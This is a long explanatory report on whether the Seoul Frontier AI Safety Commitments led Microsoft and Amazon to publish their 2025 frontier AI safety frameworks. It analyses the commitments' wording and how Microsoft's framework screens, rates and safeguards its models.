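# Did the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments cause Microsoft's and Amazon's 2025 safety frameworks?

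## Two kinds of safety review, and what Microsoft and Amazon had before May 2024

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its most advanced AI models for severe risks, and on what it does when a model turns out to have a dangerous ability. On 21 May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen AI companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments"). Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* both appeared that month.

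Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks nine months after promising them in Seoul, so the promise may have led to the frameworks. Two other developments in those months could also explain them: both companies were building more capable models of their own, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States were working on rules with similar aims. Weighing these explanations requires knowing what the companies were doing before Seoul. Both already ran large safety programmes, but of a different kind from the one they promised there.

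### What each kind of review examines

Before releasing a product, a large AI company usually conducts a responsible-AI review, which checks for harms such as bias, privacy breaches and unsafe content. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), published three weeks before the Seoul summit, describes the company's process. The team building the product writes an impact assessment, and testers attack the product to find its failures. The team then measures how often the product produces hateful, violent or sexual material, how often its answers stray from the sources it was given, and how often users can trick it into breaking its safety rules. Senior experts review the results and can demand changes before launch.

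In one example from that report, Microsoft asked NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, to try to make its image generator Designer illustrate well-known political falsehoods. Of 275 images, 12 percent had problematic content. Microsoft tightened its filters and retried the prompts behind those images, and the figure fell to 3.6 percent.

Since 2017, a separate Microsoft team, the Sensitive Uses programme, has reviewed riskier applications more closely. It handles cases where an AI system could affect someone's legal status or life chances, cause serious injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft counted 300 such cases in 2023, nearly 70 percent of them involving generative AI. Amazon covers much the same issues under eight headings, including privacy, fairness, explainability and transparency.

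A safety framework covers far fewer dangers, mainly AI that helps people make biological weapons, helps them carry out cyberattacks, or speeds up AI research. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve published frameworks. Nine contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, described in advance, at which the company must add safeguards or stop a release. Nine set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development.

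The two reviews also differ in who decides and what they can stop. A responsible-AI review at Microsoft goes through product teams and the experts who advise them, and it applies to a product or a use. It can hold back a feature, require a filter, or rule out a whole category of use. Microsoft lists such "restricted uses", which its Office of Responsible AI defines, in its answers to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a questionnaire for AI developers. Under its safety framework, Microsoft judges the model itself. The Executive Officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on release, and the company undertakes to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

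A model can pass the first review and still need the second. For example, a chatbot for laboratory staff might be polite, leak no personal data, treat users alike and follow the scientific literature closely, but also be able to guide a person with little training through the steps at which amateur attempts to grow a pathogen usually fail. Nothing in those answers would look hateful or violent, and they would score well on a test of accuracy. A safety framework instead assesses uplift, meaning how much the model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with the tools they already have. The chatbot might well cross the biological threshold that most published frameworks use in some variant, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). That threshold is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain,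 make or deploy a biological threat.

The two kinds of review overlap somewhat, because testers in a general responsible-AI programme sometimes probe for weapons knowledge too, as both companies' records show. A framework adds a threshold set before testing and a consequence for crossing it. Microsoft still keeps its framework separate from its general reviews. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, and the Frontier Governance Framework remains a standalone policy for the company's most advanced models.

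### Who already had a framework

Three developers had published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit opened. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the governments announced the Seoul commitments.

So the idea was older than the summit, and at least two companies had acted on it without a Seoul deadline. Google DeepMind acted close enough to the summit that the summit may have hurried it. All three companies were training the most capable models in the world. That did not describe Microsoft or Amazon well in 2023, and their policy statements from that year reflect it.

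### What Microsoft and Amazon had promised in 2023

In July 2023, the White House secured voluntary commitments on safe and transparent AI development from seven leading companies, according to JD Supra's *Microsoft Publishes First Responsible AI Transparency Report*. Microsoft and Amazon were two of the seven, and the commitments included testing, some of it by outsiders. Microsoft cited this in May 2024 as the reason it was preparing to let external testers probe highly capable models before release, on biosecurity and cybersecurity among other things. Amazon cited it in December 2024, when it described hiring outside firms to attack its new Nova models. The White House commitments therefore put some severe risks on both companies' test lists, but they set no result at which a company would have to hold a model back.

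The British government came closer to asking for that before the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when it asked leading companies to publish their policies in nine areas. One area was responsible capability scaling, which included the conditions under which a company would consider it unsafe to keep deploying or developing a model. Companies answer nearly the same question in a safety framework, and Microsoft's and Amazon's replies are the best record of what each had seven months before Seoul.

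Microsoft (2023) answered largely by describing its work with OpenAI, whose models it hosts, sells and builds into its own products. In 2021 the two companies had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review frontier models (those that match or exceed the most advanced general-purpose models of their time) before release. The board had reviewed GPT-4. Microsoft pointed out that the board predated any regulation or outside commitment requiring one, which is a fair point against the view that the company acts on safety only under pressure. It also wrote that it and OpenAI had "together defined capability thresholds", so the companies were already using the vocabulary of the later frameworks.

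These thresholds had a different purpose, however, which was to trigger a review by the board. Microsoft did not publish the thresholds or the findings that would lead the board to refuse a release. It referred readers to OpenAI for that company's own policy, which was unfinished. For models it might train itself, Microsoft promised only independent testing for dangerous capabilities. In the same statement, it argued for a government licensing scheme and suggested that regulators could assess practices such as "defining leading indicators of potential model risk". A leading indicator assessment later became the first step of Microsoft's own framework.

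Amazon's reply was more sceptical. *AI Safety Summit* (2023) called the measurement of frontier capabilities "an evolving science" and named no condition under which Amazon would stop. It also described how the company assessed Titan, its family of language models at the time. Staff analysed likely uses, modelled threats and ran adversarial tests. Then, in an early form of the uplift test, they compared the risk with a baseline, such as what a malicious person could do with internet access alone. Amazon concluded that Titan added no safety risk beyond that baseline.

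Amazon then listed what scientists would have to settle first. They had no shared way to define or measure a "capability". They did not understand well how capability related to risk, and Amazon warned that greater capability does not necessarily mean greater risk. They also had no provable way to restrain what a model does with its abilities. These are reasons to hesitate before basing a policy on capability thresholds. Sixteen months later, Amazon published a framework based on what it called Critical Capability Thresholds. Scientists had still not settled those questions, so something else probably led Amazon to adopt the framework.

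When Amazon endorsed the Seoul commitments, it called them in many ways "the culmination of a multi-year effort" (AWSInsider, 2024). That is a reasonable description of its testing and documentation. But the public record before May 2024 contains nothing from Amazon on thresholds and almost nothing from Microsoft.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety, also influenced both companies. Microsoft founded it with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. To join, a company had to show that it was deploying frontier models or actively building toward them, and that it had a record of building safety measures into development. Amazon's membership therefore suggests that it aimed to build frontier models, if it wasn't already deploying them. Membership also put Amazon in regular contact with the three developers that had already written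 frameworks, though it did not by itself require Amazon to write one.

### Whose models?

Both companies sell models they did not make, so "Microsoft's models" and "Amazon's models" are ambiguous phrases. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to customers through its Azure cloud and runs its Copilot assistants on them. Amazon's 2023 list of models on its cloud service Bedrock included Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 alongside Amazon's own Titan. A first-party model is one the company develops itself. In early 2024, Microsoft's first-party models were mainly Phi, a family of small models, and Amazon's were Titan.

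In May 2024, the strongest model each company sold came from another developer that had a safety framework. Microsoft relied on this in its report that month, which named OpenAI's preparedness framework and Microsoft's own Responsible AI Standard as the foundation for safely deploying Microsoft's and OpenAI's technologies. A company in that position has an obvious reason not to write its own framework, because the other developer has already assessed the strongest model and the company's in-house models are too weak to need assessing. That reason weakens once the company starts training frontier models itself, so the timing of Microsoft's and Amazon's own model programmes is a serious alternative to the summit as an explanation for their 2025 frameworks.

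### Three questions about cause

Asking whether the Seoul commitments caused the two frameworks runs together three questions that may have different answers.

In 2023 Microsoft and Amazon both had the staff, the testing routines and a direct request from a government, but neither published thresholds for severe risks. Crediting the Seoul commitments with the 2025 frameworks means assuming that, without them, the companies would never have published thresholds or would have done so much later. Their own plans for frontier models, or the prospect of a law, might have led them to publish thresholds anyway.

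A deadline can determine when a company publishes a policy, even one it was certain to write eventually. The useful evidence for why the frameworks appeared in February 2025 is when each company's models reached the frontier, when legal duties were due to begin, and what other signatories did as the Paris summit approached.

The Seoul commitments called for thresholds but, as AWSInsider noted at the time, left each company to define its own. Even a company that wrote its framework purely to meet the deadline therefore needed another source for its list of dangers, its thresholds and its rules for stopping.

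## What the Seoul commitments asked for by the Paris summit

The Seoul commitments are roughly 900 words long in the copy kept by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The sentence that follows the list of companies contains the document's only deadline. In it, the companies commit to developing and deploying their frontier models and systems responsibly, and to demonstrating how they have done so by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" no later than the summit in France.

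The thresholds had no deadline of their own. They were due by the summit because they were part of the safety framework, which a parenthesis in paragraph VIII describes as covering paragraphs I to VI. The thresholds are in paragraph II. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), said explicitly that the frameworks would outline when severe risks would be intolerable and that companies would release their thresholds before the summit. A company that published general safety principles without thresholds in January 2025 would therefore have met the deadline without fulfilling the commitment.

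The opening also lists eight existing "best practices", including red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find their failures), protecting unreleased models from theft and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound. Microsoft and Amazon had promised much of this at the White House in 2023, but the commitment to a safety framework was new for them.

### Paragraphs I to III: tests, thresholds and safeguards

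The eight paragraphs fall under three outcomes: companies manage the risks of their frontier models (I to V), they are accountable for doing so (VI), and they are suitably open about it (VII and VIII).

Under paragraph I, companies commit to assessing a model's risks across its whole life. The assessment before deployment is unconditional, but companies assess risks before and during training, and consider outside evaluators' results, only "as appropriate".

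Under Paragraph II, companies set thresholds at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and check whether a model has passed them or is getting close. A definition at the end of the document lets companies base a threshold on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or a combination of these. One company could therefore write "the model enables a novice to make a known pathogen" and another "the model raises the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by more than a set amount". Both would qualify as long as someone could assess whether a model had crossed the threshold, which probably rules out wording such as "the model is unacceptably dangerous".

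The rest of paragraph II covers how companies arrive at their thresholds, and its wording is weaker. Companies *will* set thresholds, but they *should* define them with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate" (the US government, for Microsoft and Amazon). They *should* also explain how they decided on the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. The weaker wording matters because an explanation and examples would let outsiders judge whether a threshold was sensible or merely convenient.

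The Seoul commitments leave the choice of risks and thresholds to each company. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, governments at Seoul aimed to develop proposals on both with companies, academics and civil society for discussion before the French summit. But the companies had to write their frameworks over the same months, so they could not count on having an official answer in time.

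Under Paragraph III, companies explain how they will choose and apply safeguards to keep risks within the thresholds. These could include changing how a model behaves or securing its weights, the learned numbers someone would need to steal to run a copy.

### Paragraph IV: what happens at a threshold

Under paragraph IV, companies set out the process they intend to follow when a model reaches a risk threshold. They continue to develop and deploy the model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Residual risks are those that remain after safeguards are applied. If no safeguards can keep the risks below the thresholds, companies commit not to develop or deploy the model at all.

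Suppose a company's tests show that a new model could help a novice produce a pathogen. The company might add filters, give access only to vetted laboratories, and test again. If the remaining risk is low enough, it can release the model, even though the model still has the dangerous knowledge. Otherwise, it holds the model back. If even keeping the model in-house is too risky, it stops development.

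The wording fits some thresholds better than others. Filters can lower the risk a model poses, but they do not remove the model's ability to cause harm. A company with a capability threshold therefore can't bring a model back below the threshold by adding filters, and has to ask whether its safeguards are adequate for a model above it. Companies writing frameworks had to decide for themselves what "adequate" meant.

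*Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'* (Sloan, 2024) gave the promise its popular name. The name is misleading, because paragraph IV is a rule for a decision the company itself makes, not a device for shutting anything down. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls the rule a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure to deploy. As written, the rule does that, and no other sentence in the document is as demanding. But the company also chooses the threshold, runs the test and judges the residual risk, so commercial pressure can influence each of those steps.

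### Paragraphs V to VIII: upkeep, accountability and openness

Under paragraphs V and VI, companies commit to keep investing in better tests, thresholds and safeguards, to follow emerging best practice and international standards, and to assign people and money to the work. They may change their approach as the science develops, as long as they announce the change and give reasons. Companies have made such changes. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. A company could also loosen a threshold that its next model is about to cross, and the only check would be its duty to explain the change publicly.

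Under Paragraph VII, companies commit to telling the public how they are carrying out the first six paragraphs, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The exceptions are reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model failed a bioweapons test could help someone repeat the failure, and few companies would publish their training methods. However, each company decides what is disproportionate. It should still give a fuller account to trusted actors, such as its home government, but again only "as appropriate". Paragraph VII also sets no deadline for publishing test results after a release.

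Under paragraph VIII, companies commit to explaining how, "if at all", outsiders (governments, academics, civil society and the public) take part in assessing the risks of the models, judging whether the framework is adequate, and checking whether the company follows it. A company that involves nobody can therefore comply by saying so. That admission might embarrass the company, which was presumably the intention, but paragraph VIII gives outsiders no right to see anything.

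### A promise without an enforcer

The companies' promise was voluntary. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK government's website lists as "guidance", includes no penalty for breaking the promise, no inspector and no required format, so a two-page statement and a fifty-page manual could both count as a framework.

Soon after the commitments were announced, ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* relayed Ars Technica's remark that it was unclear how anyone would hold the companies to account. In the British press release, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that regulation would have to accompany it.

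There was also a discouraging recent precedent. Around the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Politico reported that by late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give that access. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry about this for its article *AI Seoul Summit*, and also asked when the ministry would push for mandatory commitments. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

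Anyone can see whether a company has kept its promise to publish a framework, but outsiders cannot easily see whether it has let a government laboratory test an unreleased model.

### Did a company without a frontier model owe anything?

The document defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and says that all its references to models or systems mean frontier ones only. Read strictly, this covers very few models, because it excludes any that are slightly behind the best. A model that qualifies on release may also stop qualifying when a competitor launches a better one. Several of the sixteen signatories had probably never had a qualifying model by February 2025.

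On a narrow reading, the commitments did not yet require anything of those companies. Each of the first four paragraphs concerns a company's frontier models, so a company without any has nothing to assess or hold back. The framework is also meant to demonstrate how a company has developed its frontier models responsibly, which a company cannot do until it has developed one.

On a broad reading, all sixteen signatories had to publish a framework by the Paris summit. The sentence with the deadline applies to "the above organisations" and makes no exception for companies still catching up. A framework is also partly a plan, which a company can write before it has a dangerous model. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, shows that a framework can require little. The company runs inexpensive benchmark tests and publishes scores below which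 it considers its models safe. Once a model exceeds those scores, the company tests it more heavily and applies stricter safeguards.

The British government read the commitment to publish a safety framework as applying to every signatory. Its press release said that the companies would "each" publish one if they had not already done so. That autumn, its AI Safety Institute invited signatories to a conference. In the call for papers, now in the AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), the institute described sixteen companies as committed to publishing before the summit. It also asked what would help companies "yet to produce a frontier AI system and/or a safety framework". The organisers evidently knew that some signatories had no frontier model, and they offered those companies support rather than an exemption. Outside researchers read the commitment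 the same way. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) treats all thirteen signatories that had not yet published a framework as committed to doing so before the Paris summit.

The broad reading is better because the government that helped secure the promise openly held it, and because the narrow reading would make many of the signatures nearly meaningless. Still, a company that wanted to skip the deadline could plausibly have cited the definition in the document.

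The choice of reading matters less for Microsoft than for Amazon, because the definition includes systems as well as models. Microsoft was running its Copilot assistants on OpenAI's strongest models, so it could hardly claim to deploy no frontier system, whatever the quality of its own Phi models. Amazon could make that claim more plausibly. It sold access to Anthropic's Claude, but offering another developer's model through a cloud service does not clearly make it Amazon's own frontier system. If the narrow reading is correct, whether Amazon owed a framework in February 2025 depended largely on how good its own models were by then.

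### How it could still work

A company that ignores a voluntary promise harms its reputation, and the harm depends on how many people notice. Failure to meet the Seoul commitments would be easy to notice because the governments had named every signatory and the deadline was the Paris summit, which ministers, journalists and competitors would all attend.

Executives at both companies also publicly supported the commitments. In the press release, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, traced the company's work on responsible AI back to 2016. He called the commitments an important acknowledgement that safety frameworks must help address risks emerging at the frontier, and wrote that the industry must keep adapting its policies and frameworks as science and society's expectations change. David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel and head of global public policy, wrote that Amazon was proud to endorse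 the commitments. He described them as the culmination of a "multi-year effort" to establish global norms for frontier AI, and agreed that companies should be transparent about how they manage the risks of frontier models and about "honoring their global commitments".

Neither Smith nor Zapolsky mentioned thresholds or the deadline, or said that his company would produce a new document. OpenAI's Anna Makanju, by contrast, could point to the Preparedness Framework her company had adopted the year before. The omissions don't mean much, since press-release quotations are rarely specific. But Smith endorsed the idea of safety frameworks by name, and Zapolsky tied Amazon's credibility to keeping promises of this kind, so either company would have found it awkward to arrive in Paris without a framework.

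In September 2024, between the two summits, the British government announced a conference in San Francisco that November, where developers would discuss how to put their Seoul promises into practice (UK government, *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit*, 2024). The AI Safety Institute organised it with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, for about 100 invited guests. Signatories could present draft frameworks for comment, which gave them a reason to have a draft eleven weeks before the deadline. In *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson (2025) collected current thinking on how to write a framework, covering risk assessment, mitigation and governance. They submitted the paper on 5 February 2025, too late to help much with frameworks published that week.

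Outside groups tracked whether companies had published their safety frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* publicly lists the companies that have published one and those that agreed to but have not. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, treated 10 February 2025, the summit's first day, as the deadline and gave the original signatories letter grades.

This kind of pressure is better at getting companies to publish a document than at shaping what it says. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on the day of the announcement, described the commitment as about the best available, short of every company adopting a specific policy. But it also observed that people paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks contained, and might not notice if a company published a "basically meaningless" one.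 A company that acted only because of the deadline would therefore probably publish close to it and commit to as little as the wording allows.

Google's case shows how limited the pressure was once a company had published its framework. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but, as TIME reported, did not publish detailed information on its safety tests for over a month. When a member of Parliament asked about this in July, the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). Clark named no consequence for those that did not. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025). Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling them.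 The dispute could not be settled because paragraph VII set no timetable and no one had been appointed to rule on the matter.

### The last signatories, and Paris

On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit, the British government added Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai to the list, bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025) described Nvidia as principally a hardware developer, which again suggests that the organisers did not require companies to have their own frontier model to join. The Paris deadline can have done little to prompt these four to start writing, so the original sixteen are the better test of whether it worked.

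By then, the summit they were all preparing for had changed character. The French called it the AI Action Summit, where the British had called theirs an AI Safety Summit. The title of the closing declaration, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), reflects its priorities. Its signatories noted the voluntary commitments made at the earlier summits but did not build on them. Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, found that speakers in Paris emphasised the benefits of AI over its risks, and concluded that the future of the Seoul commitments was an open question.

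Some companies still treated the Paris summit as a reporting date. In a post for the summit, OpenAI cited its Seoul commitment as a reason for revising its Preparedness Framework later that year. But governments showed much less interest in the frameworks in Paris than they had in Seoul, and groups such as METR and the Midas Project did most of the checking on which companies had kept their promise.

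## How Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework works

Microsoft wrote on the first page of version 1 of its framework, dated February 2025, that the policy "has its genesis in" the Seoul commitments. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) gives the same origin, but it also lists the framework among the new model policies that Microsoft wrote while preparing for new laws, including the European Union's AI Act.

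Microsoft had an obvious interest in showing that it had kept its promise, but it could have claimed a more flattering origin for the framework, such as the review board it set up with OpenAI in 2021, before any government had asked for one. Its decision to credit the Seoul commitments instead is reasonably good evidence that they prompted the work, though Microsoft might have written a framework anyway.

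Microsoft also seems to have finished version 1 in a hurry. Two sentences about security appear twice on the same page. The rule on how far safeguards must lower a model's risk contains a typo ("remains at lor medium"). The change log dates the version "[8] February 2025", with square brackets that look like a drafter's reminder to confirm the day. The Paris summit opened on 10 February. These slips are weak evidence, and they relate more to when Microsoft published the framework than to why it wrote one.

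### Which models Microsoft screens

Under the framework, Microsoft screens its most advanced models with general benchmarks, then examines and rates the ones that stand out. It adds safeguards according to the rating, and executives decide whether to release the model. Microsoft calls the screening the leading indicator assessment. A model must undergo it if a Microsoft team is optimising it for frontier capabilities, if Microsoft has some other reason to expect such capabilities, or if its pre-training took more than 10^26 FLOP. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from text, and a FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

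The compute trigger is the only one of these conditions with a number in it. Engineers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on one of the company's reasoning models, reports that the model uses 35 billion parameters at a time and was pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the word fragments it reads. Those figures imply about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training compute, a sixteenth of the trigger.

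Microsoft called the link between compute and performance imperfect. It expected to revisit the figure as developers found other ways to improve models, such as giving them more time to reason before they answer. It dropped the figure a year later.

### The leading indicator assessment

At this stage Microsoft runs benchmarks of six general abilities: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long documents, spatial understanding, planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering. It does not ask the model about pathogens or malware at this point. Microsoft regards the general abilities as precursors to dangerous ones. A model that could guide someone through making a nerve agent would presumably be good at chemistry in general, and a chemistry benchmark is cheaper and safer to run than a weapons test.

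Microsoft includes a benchmark in the set only if it meets three conditions. The best models should typically score below 70 percent on it. It must measure an advanced general ability, such as mathematical reasoning, rather than an application, such as predicting financial markets. It also needs enough questions to even out the randomness in a model's answers.

The 70 percent rule keeps the screening sensitive to large gains in capability. When the best models already answer nearly every question correctly, a much stronger model can score only slightly higher, so the benchmark no longer shows the jump that Microsoft is looking for. The mathematics competition AIME 2025 would now fail the rule, since Microsoft AI reports a score of 97.0 percent on it for MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft therefore has to keep replacing its benchmarks, which makes it harder to compare a model's results with those of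 its predecessors.

Microsoft runs the assessment during pre-training, when pre-training ends, and before release. It then repeats the assessment at least every six months because fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and better tools can make an existing model more capable.

A model is examined more closely only if it shows "frontier capabilities", which Microsoft defines in a footnote. The model must either make a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six abilities or exceed the frontier in most of them (at least four). This is narrower than the Seoul commitments' definition of frontier AI, which also includes models that only match the most advanced ones.

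Under the footnote's wording, Microsoft would not have to examine a new model for biological risk if it equaled a competitor's released model on all six abilities, even if the competitor's model could help a novice make a pathogen. This can be defended on the ground that a second such model adds little danger. But the competitor's model may have safeguards that Microsoft's lacks, and two models with equal benchmark scores may differ a good deal in the information about pathogens they can provide.

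Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed that April, warned that many widely used benchmarks lose validity over time and translate poorly to real-world settings. In the framework, Microsoft called benchmarks the most useful leading indicator for now and said it intended to screen for the dangerous abilities more directly as tests improved.

### The deeper capability assessment

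In the deeper capability assessment, Microsoft tests for the three abilities it tracks. The first two are giving significant help to someone who wants to develop and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, and giving such help to someone planning highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks. The third, which Microsoft calls advanced autonomy, is completing expert-level tasks without supervision, including AI research and development.

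Testers have to make a serious effort to draw out everything the model can do, which is known as elicitation. A model that fails a task when asked plainly may succeed once someone fine-tunes it, improves the prompt, connects it to tools or sets several copies to work together. The testers' effort should reflect the resources of the attacker they have in mind, so a well-funded group calls for more elicitation than a lone amateur. For each test, Microsoft records the method, the result and any doubts about whether the test is valid. Outside specialists take part "as appropriate".

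Microsoft then considers conditions outside the model, in what it calls a holistic risk assessment. This includes the model's uplift, which is how much it adds to what people can do with existing tools. Microsoft counts open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, among those tools. The comparison is sensible because a model adds little danger if it provides the same information as a free one. It also means that a model's rating could fall without the model changing, because another developer had released a dangerous model.

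The holistic assessment allows testers to consider the effect of potential safeguards in the finished product, even though Microsoft calls the result a *pre-mitigation* score. This feature is less defensible, because a team that expects good filters could argue for a medium score at the outset and avoid the further review that a high score triggers.

After the first deeper assessment, Microsoft promised in version 1 to conduct another at least every six months.

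### The ratings

Each model gets one of four ratings for each tracked capability. In shortened form, the thresholds are:

| Rating | CBRN weapons | Offensive cyberoperations | Advanced autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Does not answer, or gives only public information | Gathers public information; cannot meaningfully plan or execute an attack | Does a few basic tasks, such as software jobs of under an hour |
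| Medium | Gives a PhD-level expert some help with a known threat | Helps a low-skilled person with simple phishing or spoofing; automates parts of the planning but not the execution | Does software jobs of a few hours, but needs a person when complex errors arise |
| High | Gives meaningful uplift to an expert on a novel threat, or to someone with a STEM education on a known one | Gives meaningful uplift to a low-to-medium-skilled person in highly disruptive attacks, for example by finding unknown software flaws | Does varied jobs worth several days of work and corrects its own complex errors, or does the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level |
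| Critical | Gives meaningful uplift to an expert on a highly dangerous novel threat, or greatly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person on a known one | Gives meaningful uplift to a low-skilled person in exploiting major flaws, or lets well-resourced experts use novel strategies against hardened targets | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the human cost |

Microsoft may release a model under its ordinary responsible-AI rules if the model is rated low or medium on every capability. A high or critical rating on any capability requires further review and safeguards before release. The difference between high and critical mainly determines how strongly Microsoft protects the model against theft.

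That boundary depends on the phrase "meaningful uplift", which Microsoft does not quantify. If biology students using the model completed 30 percent more steps of a laboratory procedure in a trial than students using a search engine, one assessor could call the difference meaningful and another modest, and both would be applying the threshold correctly. Microsoft wrote that it chose qualitative thresholds for their flexibility while the science of assessing frontier risks is still young. That is a fair reason, but the flexibility also gives discretion to whoever applies the threshold.

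The design has a clear forerunner in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023, which rated models from low to critical, before and after safeguards, and allowed OpenAI to release only those rated medium or below with safeguards in place. Microsoft had worked with OpenAI on capability thresholds before then, and it had proposed leading indicators to the British government in 2023. So the Seoul commitments may explain why Microsoft wrote a framework, but they don't explain most of its contents.

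### Safeguards, re-testing and the decision to release

Microsoft makes security its first priority, because someone who steals a model's weights can run a copy without the company's filters. Every model that enters the screening gets baseline protection. For a model rated high, Microsoft promises security that would stop most cybercrime groups and insiders. It restricts access to the weights, encrypts them, layers its defences in case one fails, and has internal and external testers try to steal the weights.

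For a critical model, Microsoft promises the highest level of security but says the practices this requires still need work. It expects to use tamper-resistant workstations and to limit the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. Since weights are very large files, a slow connection would give the company time to notice a theft.

Microsoft also takes safety measures, which reduce the harm people can do with a model they are allowed to use. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and watches for abuse. It gives customers documentation on the model's limits and remaining risks. It may release models with novel abilities to a small group of trusted users first.

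After adding these safeguards, Microsoft tests the model again. If the model still rates high or critical, the team has to reduce the risk further. Once the rating is low or medium, the team sends its test results and a recommendation to the Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates. In the recommendation, the team has to argue that the safeguards have lowered the risk to low or medium, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. Because the team has to establish all three points, a model with a high rating should not be approved just because it is very useful.

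The executives must also judge whether the team tried in good faith to find the limits of the model's abilities. This safeguard is useful because poor testing can miss abilities and produce a rating that is too low.

Microsoft promises to "pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, though Microsoft itself decides what counts as sufficient. The pause would last until mitigation practices can address the risk. It covers further training as well as release, so continuing to improve a dangerous model in-house would break the promise.

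### An invented model on the autonomy scale

Suppose Microsoft trains an office and coding agent called Heron, screens it, and moves it on to the deeper assessment. Testers begin by giving Heron a plain prompt and a text editor. Heron fixes small bugs that would take a programmer forty minutes, which would earn it a low rating.

For elicitation, the testers then connect Heron to a browser and a code repository, fine-tune it on similar tasks, and have several copies check one another's work. Heron now builds features that would take a programmer three hours, but when outside software changes halfway through a job, it repeats the same failed step until a person intervenes. This performance gets a medium rating, so Microsoft may release Heron under its ordinary rules.

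Six months later, Microsoft repeats the assessment with better tools. Testers ask Heron to move a company's invoices into a new accounting system, a job that takes four working days. Heron finds that a third of the old records use a different date format, fixes its conversion program, runs it again and finishes the job. It does equally well on a market survey and a conference budget. Heron is now at the high level. To reach critical, it would have to carry out all of AI development, from research ideas to trained models, for much less than the cost of human staff.

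An eight-hour job is longer than "a few hours" but shorter than "multiple days", so it fits neither the medium nor the high level. Microsoft also doesn't say how often a model must succeed. If Heron finished half of its four-day jobs, a tester could say either that it can do them or that it cannot do them reliably.

Microsoft must bring Heron back down to medium before release, which is a larger problem. Refusals can lower a model's CBRN rating, because a model that won't discuss nerve agents gives little help to someone who wants to make one. But Heron's high rating comes from its ability to do several days of useful work, and a model that refused such work would be useless. Monitoring Heron and limiting its permissions would make it less dangerous without reducing the ability that led to its high rating.

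Microsoft could reply that the rating measures risk, which these controls do lower. The wording partly supports this reading, since the document refers in some places to levels of risk and in others to the rating of capabilities. But the autonomy thresholds describe only what a model can do.

### The best models of late 2026, and the models the framework covers

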